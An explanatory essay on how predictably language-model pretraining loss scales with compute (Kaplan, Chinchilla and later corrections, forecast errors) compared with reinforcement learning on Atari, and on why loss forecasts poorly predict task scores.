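# Predictable scaling of language pretraining and the uneven compute returns of reinforcement learning

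## Two ways of training and what it means to predict the return on compute

Pretraining and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a neural network, the kind of program behind most AI today. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network acts, receives a reward for good results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. Chatbots are pretrained first, usually with some RL afterwards. The programs that learned to play video games and Go in the 2010s were trained mainly with RL.

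Both methods use a great deal of computing power, and a lab has to commit to a large training run before it knows how good the result will be. From 2020, researchers could use formulas called scaling laws to estimate, from small runs, how well a much larger language model would predict text. One explanation for the rise of language models is that researchers couldn't make such forecasts for RL, and that labs invested where they could predict the return. Whether that explanation is right depends heavily on what "predictable" means, which in turn depends on what is measured in each kind of training.

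### Parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, or weights. They start at random values, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the output. The number of parameters is usually written as N.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper that made scaling laws famous, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its dataset of about 16 billion words came to about 23 billion tokens. D stands for the number of tokens a model processes in training.

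Compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model it follows almost directly from N and D. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again, so 4N. That is 6N per token, and over the whole run:

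C ≈ 6ND

Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, has 12 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 12 billion by 300 billion gives 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, the figure that *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses for the model. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that computation would take 250 days.

The formula is an approximation. It leaves out some compute that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, which Kaplan and colleagues judged small for the models they studied. Researchers also disagree about which parameters belong in N, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of counting them. But the formula is accurate enough to show the choice a lab faces. With the same compute, a lab can train a model of a given size, or one twice as large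 on half as much text. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats choosing this split between N and D as the main purpose of scaling laws.

### What pretraining measures

At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token.

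Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris", and the model has been given everything before the last word. If it assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. Halving that probability to 0.25 raises the penalty to 1.39, and each further halving adds about another 0.69. The penalty would be zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and about 10.8 if it spread the probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens.

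The average of these penalties over many tokens is called the cross-entropy loss, or the loss, and lower is better. Researchers measure it on text kept out of training; Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens. Some report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using either measure to compare models from different developers.

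The loss cannot fall to zero, because the next word is not always predictable. It is still a convenient measure. A single evaluation averages over millions of predictions, one for each token, and the text stays the same whatever the model does.

### What reinforcement learning measures

Reinforcement learning is very different from pretraining, as an early game-playing agent shows. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained neural networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home video game console. The agent's environment was an emulator, a program that imitates the console. At each step the agent received the screen image and chose one of the available actions, which numbered from 4 to 18 depending on the game. The emulator then advanced the game, and the change in score was the reward.

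An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action, given what it has seen. An episode is one game from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode. An agent that knocks out thirty bricks worth one point each in a game has a return of 30. Because one game can go unusually well or badly, researchers report the average return over many episodes.

The network in this agent took the last four screen images and estimated how much reward would follow each possible action. At the start of training, the agent acted entirely at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random actions fell to one in ten, and the rest of the time the agent took the action with the highest estimate. The random actions let it try good moves that did not yet have high estimates. The agent stored its recent experience in a memory, and training repeatedly drew random samples from it.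 For each sample, training moved the estimate for the chosen action towards the sum of the reward that had followed and the network's own highest estimate for the next screen.

So the network was learning partly from its own guesses, and from games played by its own policy. As the policy improved, those games changed. A language model in pretraining has neither problem, because the next token is already in the training text.

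In RL, the starting weights, some of the moves and the samples drawn from memory are random. A computer generates this randomness from a number called the seed. Two runs with the same code, settings and game but different seeds start with different networks, which play differently and learn from different experience. Pretraining runs also have seeds, but these mainly affect the starting weights and the order of the training text. The seed's effect can be much larger in RL, for reasons explained later.

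In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) calculate the compute of an RL run by multiplying the number of frames the agent sees by the number of operations it spends on each frame. They cannot use 6ND because their networks process images with small filters that apply the same parameters at many places in each image.

The larger difference is in the quantity being predicted. Loss is defined the same way for every text, although its value depends on the text and the vocabulary, whereas return is measured in whatever units the game's designer chose. A perfect game of Pong ends 21 to 0, while scores in other games run into the thousands. Mnih and colleagues had to clip every reward to plus or minus one during training so that the same settings would work across games.

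### Five meanings of "predictable"

People who call pretraining predictable and RL unpredictable may have any of five properties in mind.

One sense of predictability is reproducibility, which means that runs differing only in their seed end with about the same result. Researchers can check this by repeating a run several times and measuring the spread. When Zheng and colleagues compared model sizes, they ran ten seeds for each configuration and averaged the middle half of the results to limit the effect of outliers. Labs can afford to do this for small experiments, but at the largest scale a lab may have the budget for only one run and has to accept the result from that seed.

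On a smooth curve, performance changes gradually as compute increases, without long flat stretches or sudden jumps. Return need not change smoothly, even when the agent is learning steadily. If a game awards points only for opening a door at the end of a maze, an agent could keep getting better at navigating the maze and still score zero until it first reaches the door. As Zheng and colleagues put it, the size of the rewards does not track learning progress continuously.

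A smooth curve fitted to completed runs only describes those runs. To show that it extrapolates, a formula fitted on small runs has to correctly predict a larger run that was not used in the fit. Lourie and colleagues fitted their curves on language models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. Researchers can do the same with existing models by holding out the one that used the most compute and predicting its result from the others, a procedure called backtesting. The distance of the extrapolation matters as much as its accuracy, since a formula that works for ten times more compute may fail at a thousand times.

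A developer often needs to predict only which option will be better at large scale, rather than its exact score. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separates the error in a predicted score from "decision accuracy", which is whether small experiments pick the option that will also be better at large scale. If the forecasts for two sets of training data are too optimistic by the same amount, the developer still chooses the right one. That shared error matters more when deciding whether a larger model is worth building at all.

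Predictions also differ in transfer, meaning how much a result on one task helps predict results on another. A formula for one Atari game might hold perfectly for that game without helping a lab predict performance on the next one, let alone on controlling a robot or editing a customer's spreadsheet. Language models face a version of this problem too, because a lab measures the loss on a particular collection of text.

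The last property is relevance, meaning that the measured quantity tracks what the lab wants. Customers buy working code, correct answers and usable translations, so a forecast of loss predicts payoff only to the extent that these improve as loss falls. In game-playing RL, the measure can be closer to the goal, since a lab that wants an agent to score well at Breakout measures exactly that. Any further benefit to the lab depends on how well the agent's training transfers to other tasks.

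One of these properties can easily hold without the others. Single runs can scatter widely while the average over many seeds follows a clean formula. Loss can be extrapolated over a huge range without predicting which tasks a model will manage. Extrapolation and relevance matter most in deciding whether to spend more, because together they connect the compute a lab buys to something it values. Poor reproducibility mainly increases the number of runs needed for a forecast, since halving the uncertainty in an average takes about four times as many.

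### The argument in three premises

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early economic case for scaling laws in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They wrote that scaling laws "de-risk" the training of large models because a developer can invest a predictable amount for a relatively predictable return, which can be calculated when some economically valuable output improves smoothly with the loss. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said companies love the pretraining recipe because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas investing in research is much harder.

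Neither of them was comparing pretraining with RL in particular. Ganguli and colleagues contrast it with "speculative research projects" and Sutskever with research in general. (Ganguli and colleagues do mention RL on Atari games, in a footnote, as an example of results that differ from seed to seed.) The claim that predictability drew resources away from deep RL, meaning RL with neural networks, is therefore a more specific one, and it needs three premises:

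1. Labs could forecast the payoff from larger pretraining runs.
2. Labs could not forecast the payoff from larger deep RL runs.
3. Labs moved money, compute and staff towards language models because of this difference.

Evidence for the first premise must include predictions that held for larger models outside the fit, because a good fit to past runs is not enough. It must also include some link between loss and abilities that people would pay for. Zheng and colleagues list three things a developer wants to know before a large run: the best achievable performance, the right split between model size and data, and the right settings. A scaling law might supply only one of these. Timing also matters, because a method that became reliable in 2024 cannot explain a decision a lab made in 2020.

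The second premise, that RL does not scale predictably with compute, is hard to establish because it is a negative claim. Wide scatter between seeds, jagged curves and failed extrapolations would support it. But the lack of a known scaling law could also mean that nobody had looked properly, that the small runs were badly tuned, or that return was the wrong metric to plot. Zheng and colleagues replace return with a variant of Elo, the chess rating system, which is based on how often one agent outscores another, regardless of the margin. If RL turns out to follow scaling laws, it was never unpredictable in principle, but labs may still have had no usable forecast at the time. That weaker premise is enough to explain what they did.

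For the third premise, records of spending, hiring and computer use can show whether and when resources moved. Showing why they moved requires documents from the time of the decision, or at least testimony from people who were present. The testimony above calls for some caution because several of the Anthropic staff had worked on the OpenAI scaling laws, and Sutskever was looking back over five years. Resources might instead have moved because language models were more useful or easier to turn into products. Ganguli and colleagues also list scientific interest and prestige alongside the economic motive.

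One way to tell these apart is to look at cases where predictability and usefulness diverged. If labs spent heavily on RL compute for language models before anyone could forecast the returns, they did not need a scaling law to invest. The argument looks a good deal stronger if they waited for such laws before investing heavily.

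## How pretraining scaling laws forecast loss

Forecasting loss requires a formula that can be fitted to small training runs and still hold for a large one. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, did much of the early work, starting with data rather than compute. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) took large training sets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on a small part of each set, then on parts roughly twice as large each time, and searched for the best model at each size. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

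In all four areas the error followed a power law:

error = a × m^b

Here m is the amount of training data, a is a constant, and the exponent b is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Under a power law, every doubling of m multiplies the error by the same factor. For translation from German to English, b was about −0.128, so each doubling of the data cut the error by 8 or 9%. Theorists had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, which would mean a cut of 29% or 50%. The measured exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35. No theory explained them, so a lab had to measure its own exponents. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not seem to make it steeper.

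Hestness and colleagues already saw that predictable scaling could help plan a research budget. They wrote that progress in network design often depends on "unreliable epiphany", and they offered larger datasets and more computation as a "lower-risk complement".

### Formulas for size, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues moved the method to transformers, the network design behind almost all current language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found one power law for each resource, which holds when the other resources are plentiful:

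L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The third formula assumes that the lab chooses the best model size for its compute. C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and mean little on their own. The compute formula covered eight orders of magnitude of compute.

The formula predicts a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. The loss therefore falls to 2.37 with ten petaflop/s-days and to 2.11 with a hundred, so the absolute reduction shrinks from 0.29 to 0.26. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times.

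The runs were also reproducible. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the seed moved the loss by roughly 0.02, less than a tenth of the reduction from the tenfold increases in this example. The proportions of the network had little effect. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. The loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text that the models had not trained on was higher than the loss on the training text by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell in parallel. A forecast for one collection of English text therefore applied fairly well to others.

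A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so it is easy to extend. Kaplan and colleagues knew the line had to bend somewhere, because it falls towards zero and the loss on real text cannot. They also estimated where their own formulas would contradict each other. Their recommended allocation added few tokens as compute grew, so L(C) would eventually predict a lower loss than L(D) allowed for that little data. They put this point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, though the compute could be off by a factor of ten either way. It was many orders of magnitude beyond the models in their paper. OpenAI's GPT-3, which followed in the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 3,600 petaflop/s-days by the 6ND rule.

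They also acknowledged that, without a theory behind the formulas, it was hard to tell when to trust them.

### The floor under the curve

A second OpenAI paper supplied the bend. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video, mathematics problems and images paired with captions, and fitted a power law plus a constant:

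L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x can be model size, data or compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x becomes. In the paper's interpretation, it estimates the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that even a perfect model would face. The second term is the reducible loss, which a better model could remove.

A small drop in total loss can be a large drop in the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the fitted floor is 3.13, and the formula gives a loss 0.034 above it with one petaflop/s-day of compute. Ten times the compute brings that down to 0.022. This cuts the reducible loss by 35%, although the total loss falls by only 0.4%.

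Even with results from GPT-3, Henighan and colleagues could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of text, which is the floor for language loss, so they used a plain power law for language. That was reasonable when models were still far above any floor, but it makes extrapolation too optimistic. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six models from the Pythia family with and without a floor, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a plain power law fitted to Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. By Kaplan's formula, lowering the loss by that much takes more than a tenfold increase in compute.

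### What the formula gives for Gopher and Chinchilla

The formula that most researchers now use came from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens. They combined size, data and floor in one equation:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

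with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Putting those numbers into the equation gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the third term. Gopher was large enough, and had read too little. The team then trained a second model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text: 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the equation gives

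1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The two runs used about the same compute, close to 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. By the formula, splitting it differently between model size and training data lowered the loss by about 0.06.

The best split follows from the same equation. With compute fixed, making the model 1% larger means training on about 1% fewer tokens. The larger model lowers the size penalty by α percent of its value, and the missing tokens raise the data penalty by β percent of its value. The split is compute-optimal when these two effects cancel:

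α × (size penalty) = β × (data penalty)

For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so moving compute from parameters to tokens would lower the loss considerably. The optimal model size grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, model size and data should both grow roughly as the square root of compute.

### A straight line with the wrong slope

Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that the optimal model size grows with compute C as C^0.73. A lab with ten times more compute should therefore make its model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by 3.2.

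The disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules for model size is easy to miss at small scale, but it widens with compute. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's rule and 2.86 billion under their own. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one did better. Extended to Gopher's budget, which is 576 times larger, Kaplan's rule gives roughly 480 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives just under 70 billion.

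Labs followed the first rule for about two years. They trained GPT-3, Gopher and the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 on about 300 billion tokens each, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Training usually works best if the learning rate falls to a low value by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. The loss measured partway through such a run is higher than the same model would have reached with a schedule that ended there, so their measurements understated how well short runs could perform.

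It was a plausible explanation, and it turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result with over 900 training runs of their own and then changed the setup one piece at a time. On RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages, this was the outcome:

| Setup | Exponent for optimal model size | R² of the fit | Optimal tokens per parameter |
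|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count, which omitted about 10% of the compute for a large model but around 90% for the smallest models.

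Warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Many small models should have stopped training before then, but they had to continue to complete the warmup. This made small compute budgets seem to need many tokens per parameter.

The last correction was to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Kaplan and colleagues had fixed it at about half a million tokens, so small models received only a few hundred updates. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and another optimizer setting for each model size, the exponent was 0.5 even without learning-rate decay. Matching the decay to the length of each run, which addressed the cause Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, had lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

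All three mistakes caused the largest errors for small models. Errors at one end of a fitted line change its slope, which distorts any extrapolation from it. The fit statistics did not reveal the problem because they measure scatter around the line, and a bias that changes smoothly with model size adds no scatter. The misleading exponent had the highest R² in the table (R² measures how closely the points lie to the fitted line, with 1 being perfect) and a narrow confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.85.

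Agreement across domains could also have come from a shared bias. Henighan and colleagues had found an exponent of about 0.7 for images, video and mathematics as well as language, which made the rule look almost universal, but their results came from the same lab and similar methods.

These corrections changed the loss curve much less than the recommended model size. According to Porian and colleagues, their changes to warmup, batch size and learning rate lowered the loss considerably for small models and only marginally for larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues had already calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Because the loss changes so little near the best size, it is easy to forecast, but the exact best size is hard to find.

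### The error in Chinchilla's own fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. In the first, they followed the training curves of many models and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes on each. The loss at each budget forms a valley when plotted against model size, and the model size at the bottom is the best for that budget. In the third, they fit the equation for L(N, D) and derived the split from it.

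The resulting exponents for model size were similar, at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, but the third method's constants lead to different recommendations at large scale. For a model with a trillion parameters, the recommended amount of training data is 21 trillion tokens under the first method and 94 trillion under the third.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found out why. DeepMind had not released its data, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable training runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. The published equation fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding. DeepMind's paper gave the exponent β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, which inflates the equation's penalty for limited data by about 13% for datasets of around 100 billion tokens. The fitting code also averaged the errors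 instead of summing them, which made them so small that the program stopped too early. The same mistake produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455, so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team confirmed the mistake.

The table compares the two sets of constants. The losses come from putting each model's size and data into the equation.

| Constants | Floor E | Loss for Gopher | Loss for Chinchilla | Best tokens per parameter at this scale |
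|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.97 | about 20 |

The original and corrected constants give predicted losses that differ by less than 2%, but the amounts of data they recommend differ by more than a factor of three. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla almost exactly meets the condition for the best split of compute between parameters and data, since both sides of the equation round to 0.028. DeepMind had chosen the right split because it relied on its first two methods, and it trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter.

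The corrected equation also gives an estimate of how much compute the earlier advice wasted. Its constants imply that a run with the best split between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's rule holds up under sizable changes to the inputs of the fit. But the best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the Chinese lab DeepSeek found that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

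Labs don't always aim for the best split between model size and data, because they have to pay to run a model as well as train it, and a small model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama trained on about 143 tokens per parameter, its successor on 286, and the 8-billion version of Llama 3 on 1,875. The refitted equation predicts that the last model's loss would be about 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's despite a fifth more training compute, but the model is almost nine times smaller. (The real models used different data and vocabularies, so their measured losses are not comparable.) Meta could make that trade deliberately because a formula for L(N, D) predicts loss for any combination of size and data, even far from the optimum, although 1,875 tokens per parameter is well beyond the ratio in most of the runs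 used to fit it.

### Forecasts of runs that had not finished

All the fits so far describe completed runs. Zheng and colleagues' main criticism of the early work is that the 2020 and 2022 formulas explained observed data, but nobody validated their predictions at larger scales.

Chinchilla confirmed a forecast made from much smaller training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used runs at nine fixed compute budgets, the largest 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, to predict that a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would beat Gopher on the same compute. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using about 190 times the largest of those budgets. It had lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of English text and code.

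This comparison was only a loose test of the formula, though, because it confirmed which of two models was better without checking a predicted loss against the measured one. The models also differed in more than size. Chinchilla used a newer optimizer and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training, and these changes alone lowered the loss in a smaller experiment. With only two runs at that scale, Hoffmann and colleagues could not show that 70 billion parameters was better than 40 billion or 100 billion. They also noticed a slight curve in the lines they had assumed were straight, which suggested that the best model might be even smaller.

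The GPT-3 results provided a check on Kaplan's law for loss within the year. Henighan and colleagues list a compute formula from the GPT-3 paper with an exponent of 0.048, compared with Kaplan's 0.050. At GPT-3's compute, Kaplan's formula gives a loss of 1.76 and the later one gives 1.73. By the end of 2020, OpenAI could therefore see that a curve fitted to models of at most 1.5 billion parameters had come within about 2% of the trend at 175 billion. However, Kaplan's results also led labs towards the wrong model size.

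The best-known forecast in the strict sense is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the large run started, without using any of its partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

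That is a long way to extrapolate, and it answers the objection about hindsight. But outsiders have to take much of it on trust, because the report shows the result on a chart and omits the model's size and total compute. Published forecasts may also be a biased sample, since a company has little reason to publish one that failed.

*DeepSeek LLM* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is more open about its method. DeepSeek fitted a curve to small runs and closely predicted the loss of two much larger models, with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters, which used up to about 1,000 times as much compute. It also produced formulas for the best split of compute between model size and data, and for the best batch size and learning rate. Zheng and colleagues credit this work with being the first to cover all three and test the results at larger scale. When looking for the best batch size and learning rate,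 DeepSeek counted every combination within 0.25% of the lowest loss as near-optimal, since smaller differences are hard to tell from noise.

These forecasts all depend on a fixed recipe. The small models use the same data, architecture and training method as the large model, and their settings change with size according to a rule. A lab that switches to better data partway through scaling up has to start again with new small runs, because each curve applies only to the recipe that produced it. The usual equation also assumes that the model sees each piece of text about once, so it can't represent overfitting, where a large model that repeats a small dataset starts to memorize it and the loss on new text rises.

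### How large the errors are

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) is the broadest survey of how accurate forecasts typically are, as opposed to the successes that labs publish. They used results from 485 published models to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws, each predicting a larger model's loss from smaller models. They concluded that an error of about 4% was roughly the best a forecaster could expect, because changing the random seed can move the loss by nearly that much. They considered forecasts with errors of up to 20% still useful for some decisions.

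This is far more seed noise than the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues reported, which is under 1% of the loss. The difference probably arises because Kaplan's team trained similar models in one setup, while the survey drew on many developers.

The Pythia backtest in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* used LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. With a floor in the formula, the average error was 5.9% for one version of the training data and 10.2% for the other. Without a floor, it was 22% for both. The errors may be large partly because LAMBADA is a narrow test, while a general sample of text averages over far more kinds of prediction.

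An error of a few percent in a loss forecast can exceed the improvement from ten times the compute. In Kaplan's formula, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%. The refitted Chinchilla equation includes an irreducible loss, which accounts for most of the loss of a model at Chinchilla's scale. For such a model, the equation predicts that ten times the compute would cut the loss by less than 3%, so a 4% error would be larger than that improvement.

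Forecasts are still useful in practice, partly because a lab that runs its own small models under one recipe can get the error well below 4%, as OpenAI and DeepSeek apparently did. Many errors also affect all the options a lab is comparing, so they matter less when choosing between them. The predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is only 1 to 3% of the loss, depending on the constants, but the small runs were still enough to identify the better model.

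Forecasting the compute needed to reach a target loss is less reliable than forecasting the loss from a given amount of compute. The curve is so flat at large scale that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Near Chinchilla's scale, a 1% difference in loss means about a doubling of compute. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of small-to-large training runs from the literature, including one from Llama 3, and fitted the Chinchilla equation to each in the standard way. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

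Those are the extremes of what the data allows, so the typical error is smaller. Part of the spread also comes from the standard fitting procedure, which often stops short of the best fit. A more thorough search usually narrows the range, but it does not always remove the problem. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but implied compute amounts that differed 75-fold.

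At least by the time of GPT-4, a lab with a fixed budget and a settled training recipe could expect to estimate its model's loss well. The budget needed to reach a particular loss was much less certain.

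## What a forecast of loss does not tell a lab

According to the formulas, Chinchilla's loss was only 1 to 3% lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly, over 7 points more than Gopher. The equation for loss doesn't specify whether a drop of a few hundredths will raise an exam score by one point, seven or twenty. DeepMind learned the size of the gain by training Chinchilla and giving it the exam.

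### How a smooth loss can hide a jump

Take a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row, such as a long sum worked out digit by digit, in which one slip spoils the answer. For simplicity, let each step be one token. A loss of ℓ on a token means that the model gave it a probability of e^−ℓ. If ℓ is the average loss over the 20 tokens, the chance that the model writes all of them correctly is

(e^−ℓ)^20 = e^(−20ℓ)

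Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss on these steps. Real curves are flatter, but a steep curve keeps the table short.

| Compute | Average loss per step | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10× | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 100× | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 1,000× | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 10,000× | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |
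| 100,000× | 0.0125 | 99% | 78% |

On a test of 100 such sums, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would get about two right. The score then rises by 12, 23 and 24 points over the next three models. Someone who had seen only the first two scores would have little reason to expect those gains. A task that needs just one of the steps improves gradually over the same range, with each gain smaller than the last.

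A model can also improve at a task without a noticeable change in the forecast loss. That loss is an average over all of the lab's text, and the tokens that determine whether a long sum is correct might be one in ten thousand. If the loss on those tokens fell from 0.4 to 0.05, the overall loss would fall by 0.000035, far less than the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to a change of seed. The overall loss can also fall because a model has become better at names, formatting and stock phrases, even if it is no better at addition.

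A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.3, which lowers the model's loss on that answer from 1.61 to 1.20. If the probability of a wrong answer rises from 0.15 to 0.35 at the same time, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

### How often forecasts of task scores hold

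Researchers called abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models "emergent", and argued about whether the jumps were real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed most of the jumps to how the tasks were scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under one of two measures that give no partial credit. The example of the sum supports this explanation, because the logarithms of the success rates in the last column (about −8, −4, −2, −1, −0.5 and −0.25) change as regularly as the loss.

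They were probably right about the cause of many jumps, but a customer who needs the whole sum right still depends on the success rate for whole sums. Converting a smooth measure back into that rate can also magnify errors in the forecast. If the loss per step were 0.06 instead of a predicted 0.05, the model would succeed at a 20-step task 30% of the time instead of 37%. At a 100-step task, it would succeed 0.25% of the time instead of 0.7%, a difference of nearly a factor of three.

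OpenAI used a smooth measure of this kind, the average logarithm of the success rate, to forecast GPT-4's coding ability. Its technical report describes predictions for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. OpenAI sorted the problems by difficulty and fitted a power law to results from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts held up well except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. However, the method works only for problems that every model in the series can solve at least once in a very large number of attempts, because there is no trend to extrapolate if the small models never succeed. At a success rate of 0.03%, one success takes about 3,000 attempts.

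The GPT-4 report also describes a task on which the trend reversed. The model must decide whether a bet was wise, given the odds and the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse because they judged by the outcome, but GPT-4 answered correctly. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

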